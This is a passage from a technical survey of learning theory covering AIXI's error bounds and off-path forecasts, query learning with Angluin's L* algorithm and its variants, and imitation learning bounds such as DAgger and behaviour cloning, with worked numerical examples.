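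For the lock, this means 1,023 failed entries in the worst case, compared with at most 10 mistakes for a learner who predicts the digits on the display. If the owner chose the code at random, the averages are about 512 and 5. With twenty digits, the worst cases are 1,048,575 and 20.

Specifying one of N outputs takes about log₂ N bits, and most of the outputs have no shorter description. For those outputs, K(μ) is about log₂ N plus a constant, so the number of errors is of order 2^K(μ), compared with only order K(μ) for passive prediction. Favouring simple codes means trying 0000000000 early, but it doesn't help find the many codes that have no short description.

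The count is so high because each failed entry gives so little information. The first rules out one code out of 1,024, which is about 0.0014 bits, while each new digit on the display rules out half of the remaining codes, which is one bit. The agent's influence on the environment doesn't contribute to the count, since the code stays the same whatever the agent enters. A forecaster who had to name all ten digits at once and heard only "right" or "wrong" would need just as many attempts. The damage is limited, unlike in hell, because 1,023 failures are about 0.1% of a million cycles.

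For larger problems, however, the search may outlast the agent. Hutter considers a lifetime of about 2^32 (four billion) cycles, but 2^K(μ) is about 10^30 for an environment of 100 bits. He admits that a bound this large is trivial in the range that interests him.

Hutter also suggests a way to rescue the bound. The agent may learn much about μ from its observations, and then only the complexity that remains given the history matters. If the owner has left the code on a note beside the lock, an agent that can read the note has almost nothing left to find out, so 2 to the power of the remaining complexity is small. Hutter uses a similar argument to show how AIXI could learn from a teacher's examples. But the argument requires an environment's weight after Bayesian updating to match its remaining complexity, and *Open Problems in Universal Induction & Intelligence* points out that in general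 it does not. The survey rates closing this gap as highly important because it would turn useless bounds into practical ones.

### The actions not taken

The theorem shows that forecasts converge on-path, meaning along the history produced by the actions the agent took. To choose well, an agent also needs to know what its other actions would have led to. Forecasts about those actions are off-path, and the theorem does not cover them.

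Suppose an agent has two buttons, A and B. It knows that A gives a reward of 1 half of the time. B always gives a reward of 1, but the agent assigns this a probability of 0.1 and assigns 0.9 to B never giving a reward. If it plans only one cycle ahead, it expects 0.5 from A and 0.1 from B, so it presses A. It learns nothing about B from pressing A, so it keeps pressing A forever. It predicts A's rewards with the correct probabilities from the start, yet it gets 0.5 less reward per cycle on average than it would by pressing B.

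A longer horizon solves this particular problem. With m cycles left, the agent can press B once and then stay with whichever button looks better. The expected total is 0.1m + 0.9 × 0.5 × (m − 1), which is more than the 0.5m from always pressing A when m is at least ten.

But suppose the agent gives a probability of 0.9 to the hypothesis that pressing B ends all rewards for good. Pressing B is then worth 0.1m and staying with A is worth 0.5m, so the agent avoids B at every horizon and never learns that the hypothesis is false. Looking ahead makes an agent try actions that might waste a cycle, but not actions that it believes would probably end all rewards. In some environments, that caution prevents the agent from losing all future rewards.

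Hutter states a condition under which on-path convergence would be enough. He calls an environment uniform if the forecasting error for every alternative is at most a fixed multiple c of the error for what actually happened:

|μ(x′ | a′) − ξ(x′ | a′)| ≤ c · |μ(x | a) − ξ(x | a)|

Here a is the action taken, x is the input that followed, and a′ and x′ are any alternatives. Both sides take the earlier history as given. When the right side goes to zero, the left side must too. For an agent that keeps pressing A, the error on the right is 0 and the error about B is 0.9, so no value of c satisfies the condition. At the ordinary lock, an agent that enters a wrong code first has misjudged that code by 1/1,024 and the right one by 1,023/1,024, so c must already be at least 1,023.

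Even accurate forecasts for all actions may not lead to the best choice when two actions are almost equally good, because a tiny error can reverse their order. Choosing the slightly worse action does little harm, and Hutter handles the problem by giving less weight to less serious mistakes. He says one can then show that the share of wrong choices approaches zero in uniform environments with a limited horizon, but he concedes that some relevant environments are not uniform.

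### Prediction as a special case of action

Sequence prediction fits into Hutter's framework. The agent's action is its guess at the next binary symbol, and its reward is 1 for a correct guess and 0 for a wrong one. The agent needs no further observation, because an unrewarded guess of 0 means that the symbol was 1. If the agent knows μ, it always guesses the more probable symbol, whatever its horizon, because its guesses don't affect later symbols. Its expected total reward is the number of cycles minus the expected number of errors, so maximizing expected reward also minimizes expected errors.

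AIXI, which is not given μ, does not match Solomonoff's predictor in this way, because it is also not told that its task is prediction. Its mixture includes environments that reward every guess, environments that reward none, and environments that reward a guess only if it differs from the last one. So when a guess of 0 goes unrewarded, AIXI cannot conclude, as a predictor could, that 1 would have been right, because 1 would also have failed in some of the environments that remain possible.

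This undermines the halving argument, which relies on M's probabilities for the two symbols adding up to at most one. AIXI instead compares the probability of a reward after guessing 0 with the probability of a reward after guessing 1, and these need not add up to any particular total. If they are 0.02 and 0.01, AIXI guesses 0, and a mistake removes only 2% of the weight.

Hutter could still prove a bound for one restricted case, in which the sequence involves no chance and the agent looks only one cycle ahead. The argument, up to constant factors, is as follows:

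1. The program for the true sequence has a weight of 2^(−K(μ)) and never drops out. It always predicts a reward for the correct guess.
2. If AIXI makes the wrong guess, the programs that predict a reward for that guess must together weigh at least as much.
3. No reward arrives, so all of those programs drop out.
4. The total weight was at most 1 to begin with, so this can happen at most 2^K(μ) times.

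For K(μ) = 100 bits, the limit is about 10^30 mistakes, while Solomonoff's predictor makes at most about 100. The count for the lock has the same form, but its 1,023 failures do happen in the worst case, whereas nobody had shown that AIXI needs close to 2^K(μ) mistakes to learn a binary sequence. Hutter could not find a sequence on which AIXI makes more than order K(μ) mistakes, and reported a "strong feeling (but only weak arguments)" that a much better bound exists. In 2009, *Open Problems in Universal Induction & Intelligence* still listed the question as open.

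A simple way to recover the old bounds is to leave every environment that reacts to actions out of the mixture. As Hutter remarks, AIXI then reduces to Solomonoff's predictor. Any extra mistakes therefore result from AIXI's initial uncertainty about whether its outputs affect the environment.

### Does an uninformed mistake count as one error?

In the heaven and hell example, an agent loses a lifetime of rewards through one unlucky first step. The usual measure counts that whole loss against the agent, because it compares the agent's total reward with that of an informed agent. Hutter found this unfair, since the agent had too little information to choose correctly. He proposed instead to follow the history the agent actually produces and count one error in each cycle where its choice differs from what an agent that knows μ would choose given the same history. The agent meets this standard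 if the fraction of wrong choices tends to zero.

All actions in hell are equally bad, so if choosing between equally good actions doesn't count as an error, the wrong first step is the only error. The same is true of the lock that jams. Hutter claimed that AIXI meets the new standard for every problem "of relevance", a qualification he added because he could not rule out strange exceptions.

A variation on the example tests this count. Suppose a signpost at the start shows the way to heaven, and reading it takes one cycle without reward. A careful agent reads it and goes the right way, while a reckless agent ignores it and ends up in hell. The table compares them with an agent at the ordinary lock and with the agent that never presses B.

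| Over m cycles | Reward lost compared with an informed agent | Wrong choices |
|---|---|---|
| Reckless agent, ends up in hell | m | 1 |
| Careful agent, reads the signpost first | 1 | 1 |
| Ordinary lock, worst case | 1,023 | 1,023 |
| Agent that never presses B | m/2 on average | m |

The reply does not help with the lock, where each failed entry is a separate wrong choice, although the failures become a negligible share of a long enough life. It rightly counts every choice of the agent that never presses B as wrong. But it does not distinguish the careful agent from the reckless one. An informed agent would not have needed the signpost, so reading it counts as an error, and the careful agent scores no better than the one that ruined its entire future. The reckless agent can't be excused for lacking information, because it could have used one cycle to get it.

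One could weight each wrong choice by the reward the agent loses by it, and Hutter mentions a weight of this kind for choices that are nearly equal in value. Reading the signpost would then count as 1 and walking into hell as m. But in the original example, which has no signpost, the unlucky first step would also count as m, which is the result the reply was meant to avoid. Weighting therefore adds a heavy penalty for recklessness, which an unweighted count lacks, but it adds the same penalty for ignorance.

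It would be fairer to compare an agent with the best that any agent could do without knowing μ than with one that knows μ. Hutter took a step toward this in 2003, when he proposed asking whether an agent of AIXI's kind succeeds in every environment in a class if some single policy could succeed in all of them. Under this standard, failing at tasks that no policy can solve doesn't count against the agent. Solomonoff's predictor could meet a demanding standard even when compared with a predictor that knows the source. For agents, according to *Open Problems in Universal Induction & Intelligence*, the major problem is to find a notion of optimality that is strong enough to be worth having and still possible to satisfy.

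## Query learning: choosing which questions to ask

Unlike Hutter's agents, a learner that only asks questions earns no rewards and cannot fall into traps, but its questions still determine what it finds out. Query learning is therefore a good setting for measuring how much a learner gains by choosing its own data.

### Waiting instead of asking

An early comparison comes from research on how a machine or a child might learn a grammar. *Language Identification in the Limit* (Gold, 1967) treats a language as a set of strings over a fixed alphabet. The learner receives one piece of information at a time and guesses a language after each. It identifies the language in the limit if, after some finite time, it always makes the same correct guess. The learner does not have to know when it has reached that point.

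Gold studied two ways of presenting a language. A text lists the strings of the language in any order, each at least once. An informant goes through all possible strings and states whether each belongs. The difference matters even for strings that consist only of 1s. Suppose the target is either the set of all such strings or some finite set of them. A learner with a text must at some point guess "all of them", or it would fail if that were the target. By then it has seen only finitely many strings, and if the text repeats only those forever, the target is finite and the guess is wrong. If the learner returns to a finite guess, new strings can appear in the text until the learner guesses "all of them" again, and this cycle can continue forever. With an informant the problem is easy. The learner guesses "all of them" until it is told that a string does not belong, and from then on it guesses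 the set of strings confirmed so far.

Gold also considered an informant that the learner can question, but asking questions does not enlarge what can be learned. A learner that wants to know whether 0110 belongs to the language can wait until an ordinary informant reaches 0110 and get the same answer. The wait can be long, since an informant that lists binary strings in order of length goes through 1,048,575 shorter ones before the first string of twenty digits, but delay does not matter for identification in the limit. By this standard, the learner benefits from being told which strings are not in the language, and benefits equally whether it or the informant chooses the strings.

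### Questions about infinitely many cases

Each of Gold's questions concerns a single string. In *Learning via Queries*, William Gasarch and Carl Smith let the learner ask about the whole target. The target is a computable set of numbers, and the learner has to find a program that decides which numbers belong to it. A question may use "and", "not", "for all", "there exists" and a fixed list of arithmetical symbols. The learner may ask "Does the set contain 17?" or "Does the set contain a number above 1,000?" As Gasarch and Hird put it in *Automata Techniques for Query Inference Machines*, the learner can "magically get the answers".

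No passive machine can identify every computable set in the limit, even with an informant. Gasarch and Hird report that a single machine can do so if its questions may use addition and multiplication. These two operations are enough to describe the run of any program, so the learner can ask whether program 57 ever gives a wrong answer about the set. A passive learner could check program 57 on a billion numbers and still not know. One way to use such questions is this:

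1. Take the first n programs on a list of all programs, starting with n = 1, and ask of each whether it ever gives a wrong answer. Discard those that do.
2. Combine the rest into one program that runs them side by side and adopts the first answer any of them gives. The combination is never wrong, though it may run forever on some numbers.
3. Name the combination as the current guess, and ask for 0, 1, 2 and so on whether it gives an answer.
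4. If it fails to answer for some number, raise n by one and start again.

Once n is large enough to include a correct program, the combination answers for every number and the guess stops changing. The learner needs only one guess if it can ask "for every number, is there a step at which this program stops with the right answer?" It asks this about each program on the list in turn until the answer is "yes".

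The result depends on what the questions can express. Gasarch and Smith proved that no machine can learn every computable set if its questions use only "next number" and "less than". Gasarch, Mark Pleszkoch and Robert Solovay showed that addition and "less than" are not enough either. Gasarch and Hird gave a simpler proof of this and showed that adding a symbol for "is a power of b", for a fixed number b, does not help. In these weaker languages, asking questions may not even reduce the number of times a learner changes its guess. Suppose the target is either a known set whose members lie extremely far apart or a set that differs from it in exactly one number. A passive learner guesses the known set and corrects itself once if a difference turns up. A learner that asks questions but is allowed only one guess must commit after finitely many answers, and there is always some altered set that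 would have given the same answers as the known set.

Sometimes a passive learner can replace the questions by waiting, as in Gold's case. *Learning via Queries with Teams and Anomalies* (Gasarch, Kinber and colleagues, 1995) considers a machine that makes a single guess and asks only whether something exists. A passive machine can imitate it by assuming that each answer is "no" and watching the data. If an example appears, the passive machine changes that answer to "yes" and starts again. The original machine asks finitely many questions before it guesses, so the restarts eventually stop. If the original may change its guess up to c times, it can be replaced by a team of c + 1 passive machines, one of which ends up right. But questions of the form "for every x, is there a y?" can enlarge what is learnable. One such question is whether a value occurs infinitely often, which no finite amount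 of data can confirm or refute.

These theorems show that a questioner can learn things that no observer can, but much of this advantage comes from the teacher. No computer could answer the question about program 57 for every possible program, because it would have to decide whether each program ever stops, and Alan Turing proved that no program can do this in general. The benefit of choosing questions is easier to judge when a teacher or an experiment could actually supply the answers.

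### The L* algorithm

The best-known case is learning finite automata. A finite automaton is a machine with a fixed number of states that reads a string one symbol at a time. Each symbol, together with the current state, determines its next state, and it accepts the string if it ends in a state designated as accepting. Turnstiles, vending machines and simple communication protocols can all be described this way. In *Learning Regular Sets from Queries and Counterexamples* (1987), Angluin showed how to reconstruct an unknown automaton using membership queries ("does the machine accept this string?") and equivalence queries ("is this the machine?", answered with a counterexample if it is not).

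Her algorithm, L*, relies on the fact that two strings lead to the same state, in the smallest automaton for the job, if no continuation ever tells them apart. The learner keeps an observation table. Each row belongs to a string and each column to an ending, and the entry is 1 if the machine accepts the string followed by the ending. Main rows stand for states that the learner has found. Every main row has extension rows, one for each symbol that could come next. Following the versions in *Learning Automata* (2024), a tutorial handout, and *Grammatical Inference* (2010), a textbook, the algorithm runs like this:

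1. Start with the empty string as the only main row and the empty ending as the only column. Fill in the entries, here and later, with membership queries.
2. Check that the table is closed, meaning that every extension row has the same entries as some main row. If one does not, it leads to a state that the learner has missed, so make it a main row and add its extensions.
3. Check that the table is consistent, meaning that two main rows with the same entries still match after any one further symbol. If they don't, add a column with an ending that shows the difference.
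4. Turn each distinct pattern among the main rows into a state, read the moves off the extension rows, and propose the resulting automaton in an equivalence query.
5. If a counterexample comes back, make it and all its beginnings main rows and return to step 2. Otherwise stop.

For example, the learner might have to identify the set of binary strings with an even number of 1s. The empty string contains no 1s, so its entry is 1. The entry for the extension 0 is also 1, but the entry for the extension 1 is 0. No main row has that entry, so the table is not closed and the string 1 becomes a main row. Its extensions 10 and 11 have the entries 0 and 1, which both occur among the main rows. The table is now closed, and it is consistent because the two main rows differ. The learner proposes an automaton with an "even" state and an "odd" state, in which a 0 leaves the state unchanged and a 1 switches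 between the two. This automaton is correct, so the learner finishes after five membership queries and one equivalence query.

That run needed no counterexample. If the target is instead the set of strings in which the number of 1s is divisible by three, the same five strings lead the learner to propose a two-state automaton that accepts only strings without any 1s. Suppose the counterexample is 111. The learner adds 11 and 111 as main rows. The strings 1 and 11 now have the same entry, 0, but adding another 1 gives 11, which the machine rejects, and 111, which it accepts. The table is therefore inconsistent, and the learner adds a column for the ending 1:

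| String | Followed by nothing | Followed by 1 |
|---|---|---|
| (empty), main row | 1 | 0 |
| 1, main row | 0 | 0 |
| 11, main row | 0 | 1 |
| 111, main row | 1 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 10 | 0 | 0 |
| 110 | 0 | 1 |
| 1110 | 1 | 0 |
| 1111 | 0 | 0 |

The main rows contain three patterns, so the learner's next proposal has three states, and it is correct. The learner has asked about 14 different strings and made two proposals.

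A general limit on the number of queries follows from how the table grows. Let n be the number of states in the smallest correct automaton and m the length of the longest counterexample. Every wrong proposal leads to at least one new pattern, and there are only n patterns, so the learner makes at most n proposals. Every new column separates rows that looked alike, which limits the table to n columns. Each counterexample adds at most m main rows. With a two-symbol alphabet, the table therefore has at most 3(n + m(n − 1)) rows. For 100 states and counterexamples of up to 200 symbols, filling all the rows and columns takes at most about six million membership queries.

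_L* Search and Inference of Deterministic Finite Automata_ (2016) describes a later version in which the number of membership queries grows only with the logarithm of m. Ronald Rivest and Robert Schapire found that a counterexample contains one place where the proposal goes wrong, and that a learner can find it by repeated halving. The learner replaces the first half of the counterexample with the main row for the state that the proposal reaches there, and asks whether the machine still gives the same answer. If it does, the fault is in the second half; otherwise, it is in the first. The learner then adds the ending after the fault as a new column. For the same 100 states, this takes about 21,000 membership queries.

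### The same automata from given data

A passive learner could try to find the smallest automaton that fits a given collection of labelled strings. Gold proved in 1978 that this problem is NP-hard, so a fast method for it would also provide fast methods for thousands of other problems, such as finding optimal timetables, for which none is known. This result contrasts less with L* than it seems to, because Gold's learner must find the smallest automaton from whatever strings it receives, which may be badly chosen. Someone who only wants good predictions might accept a larger automaton or a different kind of rule.

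Michael Kearns and Leslie Valiant closed most of this gap with an argument from cryptography. In a public-key code, anyone can encrypt a message, but only the owner of a secret key can decrypt it. An outsider can therefore produce as many pairs of encrypted and original messages as they like. A learner that could generalise from these examples to new encrypted messages would break the code. Kearns and Valiant showed that an automaton of moderate size can do the decryption once the messages have been suitably prepared. If codes such as RSA are secure, no efficient learner, whatever form its hypotheses take, can use random examples to predict the behaviour of all such automata even slightly better than a coin toss.

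Unlike the passive learner, L* has a teacher who answers equivalence queries, so it is not yet clear which kind of query makes the difference. Angluin shows how to do without that teacher. Instead of asking whether a proposal is right, the learner tests it on random labelled strings and treats any failure as a counterexample. To be 95% sure that the final automaton errs on at most 1% of such strings, it can test the first proposal on 369 strings and each later one on about 69 more than the one before, for a total of about 380,000 strings over 100 proposals. The learner then has the same random examples as in Kearns and Valiant's theorem and a similar standard of success, but it can also ask about strings of its own choice. Those queries make the problem manageable, whereas without them it is infeasible if the codes are secure.

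Asking about chosen strings is not enough alone, since a learner may never try the few strings that reveal a hidden state. Angluin's method for learning a different kind of rule combines random discoveries with chosen experiments. For example, an alarm might be connected to 20 sensors and sound when all the sensors in any one of 11 combinations are on. Switching on more sensors never silences it. The learner first proposes that the alarm never sounds and receives a counterexample in which it does, perhaps with nine sensors on. The learner then switches those sensors off one at a time, asking each time whether the alarm would still sound, and switches back on any that are necessary. The sensors left on form one of the combinations, which the learner adds to its proposal before repeating the procedure. This takes at most 12 equivalence queries and 220 membership queries. If the equivalence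 queries were answered only with "yes" or "no", some alarms of this size would take at least 1,023 queries.

Learning can sometimes be made efficient without membership queries by changing the form of the learner's proposals. Suppose an alarm depends on at most k combinations of sensors, some of which may have to be off. Angluin reports that equivalence queries alone are not enough for efficient learning if the learner must state its proposals as k combinations (again assuming that NP-hard problems have no fast methods). Either adding membership queries or allowing proposals in another form solves the problem. The difficulty here comes from restricting the form of the answer, a restriction that a passive learner would not have to accept.

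### Prediction as a series of equivalence queries

Nick Littlestone showed in 1987 that a learner who asks only equivalence queries does much the same thing as a passive predictor. The predictor receives items one by one, predicts whether each belongs to the target, and is then told the correct answer. Suppose it makes at most M mistakes, whatever items arrive. We can turn it into a query learner by always proposing the set of all items for which it would currently predict "yes". Any counterexample is an item it would get wrong, so giving it that item uses up one of its M mistakes. After at most M counterexamples the proposal must be correct, so the learner needs at most M + 1 queries.

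A questioner can also be converted into a predictor. The predictor makes forecasts from the questioner's current proposal until one is wrong, then gives the questioner that item as a counterexample. For both conversions, the learner must be free to propose whatever set its predictions define, even if that set is not among the hypotheses.

This is why the voting argument gives the same limit of log₂ N for mistakes at the display and for Angluin's equivalence queries. It also shows that an equivalence query gives the learner little control. The learner's proposal limits the possible counterexamples, but somebody else picks one, just as somebody else picks the items in prediction. Only a membership query lets the learner choose which item to hear about, so the membership query is what active learning adds to online prediction.

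Adding membership queries may not reduce the number of questions. There are about 10^430 ways to wire up an automaton with 100 states and two symbols. A majority vote among them would find the right one after at most 1,429 counterexamples, far fewer than the 21,000 membership queries of the improved L*. Peter Auer and Philip Long later proved that the best possible mistake limit without membership queries is always within a constant factor of the best total of mistakes and membership queries with them. But nobody can store a list of 10^430 machines or count their votes. L* asks more questions but needs only a table that fits easily on an ordinary computer. For automata, then, choosing the questions mainly reduces the amount of computing.

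### What to ask about a lock

The number of questions needed to find the ten-digit lock's code depends on the kind of question allowed. If the learner may ask about single digits ("is the fourth digit a 1?"), it needs ten questions. No method can guarantee finding the code with fewer, since there are 1,024 possible codes and nine yes-or-no answers can distinguish only 2^9 = 512. If the learner may ask only "is this the code?", it can need 1,023 questions, as it did at Hutter's lock with one correct output.

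Both are membership queries. In the first, the target is the set of positions that hold a 1, and the learner asks about one position. In the second, the target is a set containing only the correct code, and the learner asks about one code. Equivalence queries differ in the same way. Suppose the learner proposes a complete code. If each counterexample is a position where the proposed code is wrong, it reveals one digit, and ten counterexamples are enough. If the counterexample is only the proposed code itself, which does not open the lock, the learner learns almost nothing.

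Angluin proves that adding other types of question may not help either. In a subset query, the learner proposes a set and asks whether the target contains all of it. In a disjointness query, the learner asks whether the proposed set and the target share no members. Suppose each proposed set must contain exactly one code. If an opponent answers that each proposed code is wrong for as long as more than one remains, each question rules out at most one code. With n digits, the learner needs up to 2^n − 1 questions, however it mixes the types.

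Another type of question, the superset query, defeats this opponent immediately. The learner asks whether its proposed set contains the whole target. If it doesn't, the counterexample must be a member of the target that the learner left out. The target's only member is the code, so the counterexample reveals it.

The learner can get the same result from an equivalence query if it may go outside the list of hypotheses and propose the empty set, meaning that no code opens the lock. The only possible counterexample is the code itself. The majority vote would also propose the empty set, since no single code belongs to more than half of the 1,024 hypotheses, so it needs one question here instead of ten. L* would also receive the code in response to its first proposal, because its first table for the lock would contain only 0s and it would therefore propose an automaton that rejects everything.

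| What the learner may ask | Questions needed at worst |
|---|---|
| "Is digit k a 1?" | 10 |
| "Is this the code?", answered yes or no | 1,023 |
| "Is this the code?", answered with a wrong position | 10 |
| "Is it true that no code opens the lock?", answered with a counterexample | 1 |

The last row depends on a teacher who already knows the code. Without one, the learner could test the proposal on 369 random codes, as in the substitute for equivalence queries, but it would have a 70% chance of missing the right one. It would then conclude that no code opens the lock. That conclusion is right about 1,023 of the 1,024 codes, so it easily meets the requirement of at most 1% errors, but it is useless to anyone who wants to open the lock.

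Some families of sets are hard to learn with any type of question. Angluin describes one, found by a seminar at Santa Cruz, in which each set has one member that all the others lack and lacks one member that all the others have. If the learner must choose its proposals from the family, each of her six types of query rules out at most one set. Identifying one of 1,024 such sets can therefore take 1,023 questions, even if the learner can use all six types.

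### Finding a threshold

A favourable case shows how many fewer labels a learner can need when it chooses its own data. Suppose a glue holds below a certain temperature and fails above it, and a laboratory wants to find this threshold on a scale from 0 to 1. Testing a sample at one temperature gives one label, "holds" or "fails".

If the temperatures are random, the laboratory can estimate the threshold as the lowest temperature at which the glue failed. This estimate is more than ε too high only if no test fell within ε above the threshold, which has probability (1 − ε)^m for m tests. To be 95% sure of an error of at most 0.01, the laboratory needs 299 tests. For an error of at most one in a million, it needs about three million. In general, the number of tests needed is proportional to 1/ε.

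If the laboratory chooses the temperatures, it can start in the middle, at 0.5. If the glue holds there, the threshold is higher, and the next test is at 0.75. Each test halves the remaining range, so 7 tests narrow it to less than 0.01 and 20 tests to less than a millionth. Narrowing the range to a width of ε takes only about log₂(1/ε) tests.

Query learning reduces the number of labels needed. A passive predictor that uses the middle of the remaining range as its guess also makes few mistakes, because each mistake halves that range, but it must go through many tests whose results it could have predicted. Avoiding those tests is the main reason to use query learning when every test destroys a sample or takes an expert's time.

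Halving works because either answer rules out half of the possibilities. If the glue held only within a narrow band of width w somewhere on the scale, almost every test would fail and each failure would rule out little. The laboratory might need about 1/w tests before one sample held. Once it had found the band, it could locate both edges by halving. The search for the first success has the same structure as the search for the lock's code, and being free to choose the temperatures hardly shortens it.

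### Truthful answers, harmless questions and a reset

All these counts assume that the answers are true. After a single wrong answer at 0.5, the search for the threshold moves into the wrong half and stays there. If each answer about a digit of the code has a 5% chance of being wrong, all ten answers are correct only 60% of the time. Asking every question three times and taking the majority answer raises this to 93% if the errors are independent, but a teacher who is consistently mistaken would repeat the error. Angluin doubts that an expert could reliably answer equivalence queries at all, so she suggests random tests instead. Membership queries can also be hard to pose. To ask whether a certain kind of shadow on an X-ray indicates a tumour, someone has to produce a realistic image with that shadow and nothing else that would affect the answer.

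The questions must also be harmless, unlike wrong codes entered at a keypad that jams.

The third assumption is that the machine can be reset between questions. When L* asks about 10 and then about 11, the machine must read each string from its starting state. A robot exploring a building cannot instantly return to the entrance. It has to continue from its current position, which it may not know.

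In *Inference of Finite Automata Using Homing Sequences*, Rivest and Schapire showed how to learn an automaton without resetting it. They assume the learner can see an output in every state, such as a light that is on or off. A homing sequence is a series of inputs whose outputs always reveal which state the machine ends up in, though the learner can't choose that state. In the machine that counts 1s in threes, for example, suppose the light is on when the count is divisible by three. The learner looks at the light, enters a 1 and looks again. If the light goes from on to off, the count is now one more than a multiple of three. If it stays off, the count is two more, and if it goes from off to on, the count is a multiple of three.

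This knowledge can replace a reset. The learner runs a separate copy of L* for each pattern of outputs that the homing sequence can produce. After each homing sequence, it asks the next question from the copy for the observed pattern, treating the current state as that copy's starting state. Because the learner doesn't know the machine, it has to begin with a guess at the homing sequence. If the same question later gets different answers within one copy, the same outputs must have left the machine in different states, and the learner extends the sequence to separate them. The total number of steps remains polynomial in the number of states and the length of the counterexamples.

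Rivest and Schapire's learner still needs counterexamples from outside and collects no rewards, but in other respects it is close to an agent. Each question moves it to a new state, and its next question has to start there. The method assumes that the learner can get from every state to every other, so it can recover from any mistake and ask later any question that it cannot ask now. If some moves were irreversible, the learner might enter a part of the machine that it could never leave, and it could then learn nothing more about the rest.

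## Imitation: acting by predicting a demonstrator

When a learner cannot ask questions and exploring is impractical, it may still be able to copy a demonstrator who knows what to do. In behaviour cloning, the learner trains on the same log loss as a predictor, and the two differ only once the learner starts acting in the demonstrator's place. From then on, the learner's guess becomes the next event even when it is wrong, whereas a predictor's history always receives the true symbol.

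Suppose a display alternates between 0 and 1, and a learner predicts each digit from the one before, slipping on average once in 1,000 digits. That is 0.1 mistakes per 100 digits. If someone switches the display off, the learner has to continue the series from its own outputs, so after one slip every digit is wrong until the next slip. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) quotes a formula that fits this case, and it gives an average of about 4.7 mistakes in the first 100 digits after the display goes off.

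### How errors compound

The general limit comes from Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*. A run lasts T steps, and each step costs between 0 and 1. In the situations that the demonstrator meets, the learner's policy picks a different action with probability ε, averaged over the steps. For a demonstrator who always does the same thing in the same situation, one can derive the limit as follows:

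1. Until its first deviation, the learner meets the same situations as the demonstrator would have.
2. The chance that the first deviation comes at step t is therefore at most the policy's error rate at step t of a demonstrator's run. These T error rates average ε, so they sum to Tε.
3. After a deviation, anything may happen, but the rest of the run costs at most T.
4. The expected extra cost is at most Tε × T = T²ε.

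For T = 100 and ε = 0.001, the learner deviates in at most 10% of runs, and the limit is 10.

A policy that enters a hundred-digit code on a keypad can reach this limit. Suppose a wrong key sets off an alarm that nobody can stop, and every step with the alarm on costs 1. If the policy gets the first key wrong in 10% of runs and makes no other errors, ε is 0.001 and the average cost is exactly 10. If it instead gets each key wrong with probability 0.001, the average cost is still about 4.9.

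### Consulting the demonstrator

The limit is lower if ε is the error rate in the situations the learner itself reaches. Ross and colleagues prove this by considering runs in which the learner acts for the first k steps and the demonstrator for the rest. Raising k by one hands a single action to the learner, which changes the expected cost only if the two disagree about that action. The increase is then at most u, the largest increase in expected cost that one wrong action can cause if the demonstrator takes over straight afterwards. Going from k = 0 to k = T therefore adds at most uTε.

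If the cost counts disagreements with the demonstrator, u is 1 and the limit for T = 100 and ε = 0.001 is 0.1, a hundredth of the earlier limit. If the demonstrator needs three steps to silence the alarm, the limit is about 0.3. If nobody can silence it, u may be as high as 100 and the limit is 10 again, because consulting a demonstrator teaches a learner how to recover, which is useful only where recovery is possible.

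To lower its error rate in its own situations, the learner needs to know what the demonstrator would do there. Ross and colleagues' method, DAgger (short for Dataset Aggregation), collects this information in rounds:

1. The learner trains a policy on recordings of the demonstrator.
2. The policy acts, and the learner records the situations it reaches.
3. The demonstrator names the right action for each of them.
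4. The learner adds these answers to all its earlier data, trains a new policy on everything, and returns to step 2.

With unlimited data in each round, DAgger needs a number of rounds roughly proportional to T. After that many rounds, at least one of the policies has an error rate, in the situations it encounters, close to the lowest that any single candidate policy could achieve on all the situations collected. That lowest rate may be well above 0.001, because the learner's mistakes lead to situations that are harder to handle than the demonstrator's. *Physical AI* therefore lists an achievable error rate in the visited situations among the assumptions behind DAgger's bounds. In tests on a racing game and on Super Mario Bros., DAgger did better than earlier methods.

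*Policy-Calibrated DAgger* (2026) reports that experts struggle to give useful corrections because constant switching between their actions and the policy's makes the system oscillate. In a variant called HG-DAgger, the expert decides when to take over and when to hand back control. Another method, DART, adds noise to the demonstrator's actions, so even the first recordings show recoveries.

### When recordings are enough

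Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, showed that the apparent disadvantage of learning only from recordings, which grows with T in the two bounds, often disappears if one counts whole runs instead of single steps. Let d be the share of runs in which learner and demonstrator disagree at least once. This share is the same whichever of them is acting, because their runs are identical up to the first disagreement. A learner that disagrees with the demonstrator in a share d of the recorded runs will therefore disagree in a share d of its own runs, so it loses at most d times the highest total reward of a run.

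In a simple case, a learner may need only 1,000 recordings to imitate a demonstrator closely. Suppose there are 1,024 deterministic candidate policies, one of which is the demonstrator's. A candidate that deviates from the demonstrator in more than 1% of runs has a chance of at most 0.99^1,000, or about 0.00004, of agreeing fully with all 1,000 recordings. The chance that at least one such candidate does so is therefore below 5%. So with at least 95% confidence, a learner that picks a candidate that fully agrees with the recordings will deviate in at most 1% of runs, whether a run has 100 steps or 10,000. Foster and colleagues prove a bound of this form for log loss, which also covers candidates that act at random.

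This is consistent with the T²ε bound. If 1% of 100-step runs deviate, each with a single error, then ε is 0.0001 and T²ε is 1, the same as 1% of 100. By the new argument, a given number of recordings can make ε smaller than people had assumed.

It needs a policy class that contains the demonstrator's policy and does not grow with T. A learner that uses one rule for all steps, as most practical systems do, can meet the second condition. A learner with a separate rule for every step has far more candidates to tell apart. For a demonstrator who never acts at random, the limit on lost reward grows with the length of the run like this:

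| Rewards | One rule for all steps | A separate rule for every step |
|---|---|---|
| Total per run has a fixed limit | No growth | In proportion to T |
| Up to 1 at every step | In proportion to T | In proportion to T² |

Consulting the demonstrator can improve the right-hand column. Foster and colleagues prove that no method can in general improve the middle column when there are rewards at every step, even if it can consult the demonstrator and mistakes are easy to repair. If the demonstrator acts at random, imitation is harder for every method. The number of recordings needed can then grow with T² even with a single rule, and consulting the demonstrator does not prevent this. In experiments with a simulated walker and an Atari game, the imitator's relative loss stayed the same or fell slightly as the runs got longer.

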